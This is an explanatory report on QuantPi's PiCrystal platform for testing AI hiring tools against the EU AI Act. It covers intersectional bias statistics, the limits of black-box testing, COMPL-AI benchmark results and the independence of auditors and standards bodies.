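A customer first chooses the requirements. It can load its own risk rules or pick a ready-made set such as the "EU AI Act Package", according to *QuantPi Platform for AI Risk Management*, an entry in the OECD's online catalogue of AI tools. The platform links each requirement to things it can measure. For the ranking tool, the duty to look for bias might be measured by comparing how often women and men reach the top five. The entry doesn't list the measures in the package, and the OECD doesn't vet the tools in its catalogue.

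PiCrystal, the platform's testing engine, then builds the tests from components called embedders, metrics and perturbers, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, which covers the first year of QuantPi's European grant. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025) at the chipmaker NVIDIA write in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* that they use other AI models as embedders, which add context to the test data, and as perturbers, which add systematic or random noise. They turned to QuantPi's tools because benchmarks usually give one overall score, which doesn't reliably show where a model is weak.

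With the ranking tool, an embedder could group CVs by traits that nobody had labelled, such as writing style. A perturber could add spelling mistakes to each CV or save it in another format, and a metric would measure how far the applicant's rank moved. A sample screen on QuantPi's home page, *Test AI Smarter. Deploy Faster*, combines grouping and perturbation in a test that inserts random characters into questions at rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, with separate results for four racial groups. The company also advertises confidence intervals, which show how uncertain each result is.

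The engine runs these tests by sending inputs to the system and recording the outputs, without looking inside. A bank can therefore test a tool it has bought even if the supplier keeps the code secret. According to the OECD catalogue, QuantPi's approach "does not require access to customer data". This presumably means the data stay on the customer's own computers, since testing a hiring tool for bias requires information about applicants.

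QuantPi claims that PiCrystal delivers results more than five times faster than "assessing each risk individually". The claim doesn't compare PiCrystal with a competitor's software or a human auditor, and the company gives no measurements to support it in the project report. QuantPi says the engine is faster because it avoids repeating calculations. Suppose five tests all need the ranking tool's scores for the same 10,000 CVs. Running them separately takes 50,000 queries, while storing and reusing the scores takes 10,000. The saving shrinks if the tests need different inputs, as robustness tests do, since every altered CV is a new query. Reuse also fits the engine's origins in software for explaining AI decisions. PiCrystal split existing explanation methods into "building blocks" and recombined them, according to Creative Destruction Lab's *QuantPi*, a profile from a start-up programme.

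The last step is reporting. A data scientist sees results by metric, subgroup and scenario, a lawyer sees links to legal clauses and standards, and the board sees a few indicators of the remaining risk. Adamidis recommended such tailored reports in his 2025 article. Bieringer adds in CORDIS that they all "must derive from the same statistical evidence base", so that anyone can trace a statement made to the board back to a specific test result. This makes disagreements easier to resolve, but an error in the shared data also reaches every report.

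### The Stepstone test and the problem of small groups

In its best-known test of a hiring system, QuantPi tested the job platform Stepstone's candidate recommender, which used a large language model. This was a "proof-of-value" project, meant to show that a product is useful. QuantPi's partner was TÜV AI.Lab, a joint venture founded in October 2023 by five German TÜV companies, which inspect and certify products. The laboratory develops test methods and measurable criteria for conformity, according to EUSAiR's *TÜV AI.Lab GmbH*.

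HPE's *QuantPi* lists a white paper by the three organisations, "Bias in HR", as further reading. The CORDIS article on the test gives no sample size, fairness measure or result, so it provides no evidence of whether Stepstone's recommender is fair. The only lesson it reports is that tests of employment AI need data sets large and representative enough for intersectional testing, which examines combinations of characteristics, such as sex and age.

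An invented example shows why combinations matter. Suppose 400 equally qualified people apply through a recommender, 100 in each of four groups, and it recommends them at these rates:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Older | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| All ages | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The recommender picks 40% of men and 40% of women, so a test for sex discrimination finds nothing, and neither does a test for age discrimination. Yet the selection rate for younger women is 20 percentage points lower than for younger men, and the rate for older men is 20 points lower than for older women. If the provider had set the threshold used earlier, that women's rate must be at least 90% of men's, the recommender would pass overall with 100% but fail among younger applicants with 60%.

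Splitting applicants into smaller groups makes each result less certain. The usual 95% margin of error for a rate *p* measured on *n* people is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so halving it takes four times as many people. At a rate of 50%, the margin is about 22 percentage points for 20 people, 10 for 100 and 5 for 400.

A comparison between two groups is even less certain, because both rates can be off. With 100 people in each group, the 20-point gap between younger men and younger women has a margin of error of about 13 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. With 20 in each group, the margin is about 30 points, and the same gap could easily be due to chance. A provider that tested the smaller sample could truthfully report finding no statistically significant difference.

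Large data sets help only if they contain enough people from each group being compared. If one applicant in a hundred belongs to a particular combination of sex, age and ethnic group, finding 100 of them takes about 10,000 applicants. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, since two sexes, three age bands, five ethnic groups and disability status make 60 groups and 1,770 possible pairs. If the provider applied the usual 5% significance test to each pair, it should expect nearly 90 false alarms from a perfectly fair tool. It can require stronger evidence for each pair, which takes even more data, or decide beforehand which combinations matter most. Software that generates tests automatically makes it easy to run all 1,770, so the provider has to decide how to interpret the results before seeing them.

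Other hiring projects point to the same problem. AEQUITAS's *Introduction and background* reports that an assessment of a recruitment recommender from the staffing company Adecco found unbalanced demographic data and a need to consider intersectional fairness. The assessment also found a risk of proxy discrimination, where a harmless-looking detail such as a postcode stands in for a protected characteristic. In AI Verify Foundation's *Fairly AI x Mind* (2025), the testing firm Fairly AI checked a hiring system for uneven scores, including across combinations of sex and race. It tested the system against New York City's Local Law 144, so the project supports the method but doesn't show what an EU authority would accept.

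### Which requirements a test can check

Even a large, well-designed test can check only some of the AI Act's requirements. *Assessing High-Risk Systems* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) divides ways of checking compliance into controls and testing. Controls establish that a safeguard, procedure or document exists, for example that a person can override the system, while testing measures how the system behaves. The researchers, from public institutes in Luxembourg and Sweden, treat the two as complementary.

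They list 66 methods under 11 broad requirements and label about a fifth of them as tests. The tests are unevenly spread:

| Requirement | Methods listed | Of which tests |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | 7 | 5 |
| Fairness | 5 | 2 |
| Privacy and data governance | 9 | 1 |
| Risk management | 9 | 1 |
| Technical documentation | 5 | 1 |
| Human oversight | 7 | 0 |
| Quality management | 4 | 0 |
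| Record-keeping | 4 | 0 |

The counts don't measure how important each method is, and the framework is a proposal with no legal force. Some of its methods, such as tracking energy use, come from ethics guidelines and go beyond what the Act requires of a hiring tool. But the framework gives a fair idea of where a product like PiCrystal fits. The engine can measure how accurate the ranking tool is, how stable it is when a CV changes slightly, and how its results differ between groups of applicants. Those measurements belong in the technical documentation. They would be a substantial help to a company that has its procedures in place but lacks measurements.

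Human oversight is harder to classify than it appears in the table. A provider could test it by giving recruiters rankings with deliberate errors and counting how many errors they catch. This would probably be more informative than checking that the screen has an override button. But it would test the recruiters and the screen, so querying the model could not replace it.

The provider decides the intended use, which determines which tests make sense. Software also can't check whether a company's quality management system assigns responsibility to the right people, or whether those people follow the procedures they signed.

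Testing for fairness requires choosing a metric before setting a threshold. Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness metrics for recommender systems, and no single one is correct, according to *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), which examines a recommender at a Danish recruitment agency. Researchers designed most of these metrics without considering how the different people affected experience unfairness.

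Two reasonable fairness metrics can give conflicting results for the same tool. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women meet its requirements. A tool that recommends exactly those 100 people treats qualified men and women alike, but recommends 60% of the men and 40% of the women. To make the overall rates equal without changing the total, it would have to drop ten qualified men and add ten unqualified women. PiCrystal could calculate both metrics, but choosing between them depends on the law and on why fewer women met the requirements. If the job advert demanded ten years of uninterrupted work for no good reason, the requirement itself may be unfair.

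QuantPi doesn't dispute that people have to make these choices. According to the CORDIS article on its approach, people define the intended use, choose the definitions of fairness and safety, set the thresholds and make the final decision on releasing, postponing or withdrawing a system. The software measures the risk, but "accountable people decide what level of risk is acceptable". This division of labour is sensible, but a busy provider may accept the default measures in a ready-made "EU AI Act Package" without asking whether they suit its tool, in which case QuantPi would have made part of the decision.

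*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes another limit of testing through queries. Queries show only how the system responds to inputs that somebody tried. If the ranking tool marks down graduates of one women's college and no test CV mentions that college, the tests may not reveal the fault. An auditor who could also examine the training data and the model's internal workings would be more likely to find it.

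Results also go out of date. CORDIS lists changes that can invalidate earlier tests, including a model update, a revised prompt, new source documents for the system to search and a change in the incoming data. The provider of a ranking tool built on another company's language model may not control all of these changes. It should record the exact version it tested and repeat the tests when something changes. Automation is probably most useful for these repeat tests, because a person can run a thorough bias test once, but few companies would pay for that after every revised prompt.

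### Comparison with COMPL-AI

How to translate the Act's requirements into measurements is open to argument. INSAIT (2024), a research institute in Sofia, launched the free evaluation framework COMPL-AI with ETH Zurich and the company LatticeFlow AI in October 2024. Its developers translated the Act's broad requirements into technical ones, linked these to 27 benchmarks and published both the mapping and the software. A critic can therefore look up which benchmark is used to measure fairness and argue that it is the wrong one. Buyers of QuantPi's package should ask for the same information.

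The developers used COMPL-AI to evaluate models from OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and others. Most did well at avoiding toxic and harmful content, but many scored only around 50% on cybersecurity and fairness benchmarks. INSAIT concluded that several high-performing models fell short of regulatory requirements. That conclusion is too strong, because the Act sets no pass mark for these benchmarks. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the mapping will stay relevant longer than the scores.

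The developers acknowledged that copyright and user privacy were still hard to benchmark. European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier welcomed the project as a "first step" in translating the Act into technical requirements, which is well short of approving it as proof of compliance.

COMPL-AI also evaluates general language models, while the high-risk duties depend on what a system is for. A model with excellent fairness scores could still rank applicants badly if the provider wrote a poor prompt or used unsuitable criteria. QuantPi's approach has an advantage here because customers can adapt the tests to their own systems and data. But outsiders will find the results harder to compare, because two providers may have chosen different tests.

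### The claim about EU standards

CISPA made a much stronger claim for QuantPi when it announced the company's European grant in February 2024. Müller wrote that the platform "verifies" an AI system's ability to pass strict tests based on EU standards. The AI Act had no harmonised standards at the time, so nobody could have verified that a system would pass tests based on them.

Müller may have meant other standards. In its later project report, QuantPi claimed to assess conformance with the content of more than 100 standards and regulations, including the Act, the international standard ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk management and a risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Following the ISO standard or the NIST framework may be good practice, but neither gives a provider the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. The number of documents is also weak evidence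 of how thoroughly QuantPi assesses conformance with each one. Many clauses in such documents concern management, and software that queries a model can't check those.

The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, does not make the claim true because it covers quality management. All four methods Buscemi and colleagues list for that requirement are controls. A provider could store its policies and audit records on QuantPi's platform, but testing the ranking tool would not verify them.

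A more modest claim would be easier to defend, namely that the platform can measure whether a system meets thresholds the provider chose with the Act in mind. The ranking tool's provider would use those results in its own conformity assessment and would still be liable if the thresholds were too lax.

### Auditors, standards bodies and independence

In March 2024, QuantPi and the auditing firm BABL AI announced that providers would be able to buy BABL AI's "independent audit services" through the same platform. Werner reported that, in the announcement, Adamidis said QuantPi has the technical expertise to validate insights into an AI system's risks, benefits and compliance status, while BABL AI adds knowledge of auditing and certification. Together, he said, they offered customers "a truly holistic AI governance solution".

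BABL AI's chief executive, Shea Brown, gave a more practical reason, saying that auditors need "detailed visibility" into a company's AI systems and that working through QuantPi's platform would provide it without disrupting the client's work. An auditor who can see the original test results, with dates and model versions, doesn't have to rely on the client's summary. The client also avoids producing the same evidence twice.

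However, the arrangement could make it harder for the auditor to criticise the tests. If BABL AI gets clients through QuantPi's platform, it has a commercial reason not to conclude that QuantPi's metrics are unsuitable or its samples too small. The two firms disclosed no financial terms in the announcement, and there is no evidence that the partnership has influenced an audit. They still had ties in February 2025, when the page for BABL AI's podcast interview with a QuantPi data scientist also advertised QuantPi's events.

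Article 31 of the Act requires a notified body to be independent of the provider whose system it assesses. The maker of a ranking tool assesses its own system, so any audit it buys is voluntary and this requirement doesn't apply. A bank shown a favourable audit should therefore ask who chose the auditor and the tests. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) calls external reviews of risks from the most advanced AI models "far from independent", although that judgement concerns the large AI developers and not QuantPi.

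QuantPi also wants to influence the rules that its customers will have to follow. The company says on its home page that it works with European standards bodies and market surveillance authorities, and claims, "We don't just follow the standards, we shape them." The page doesn't identify the standards or QuantPi's contributions. In a testimonial there, Thomas Caspers, vice president of Germany's federal cybersecurity office, praises the company's expertise, calling it a "competent exchange partner", but doesn't endorse any test result.

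Standards committees need people who have tested real systems. Without them, a standard might require a bias test for groups so small that no employer could supply the data. Other test makers also take part. MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, reports that two international standards on AI testing now refer to its work.

But a company that sells tests benefits if a standard calls for the kind of test it sells. The danger is greater with harmonised standards because they carry a presumption of conformity, which courts as well as authorities will apply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*. A standard that accepted separate averages for sex and age would let the recommender in the example above pass. Test makers might well object to such a rule, since intersectional testing gives them more work to sell, but their commercial interest matches the applicants' only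 on that point.

Job applicants need their own representatives when standards are set. Speakers at a 2026 panel on recruitment AI called for worker representatives, equality bodies, civil society and affected communities to take part alongside technical and legal experts (Leiden University, 2026). They argued that bias in hiring also comes from workplace cultures, past inequalities and assumptions about what makes a candidate suitable.

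These links do not make QuantPi's measurements wrong. A bank that wants more assurance about the ranking tool could ask an auditor with no ties to the platform to repeat the bias test on CVs that neither the provider nor QuantPi selected.
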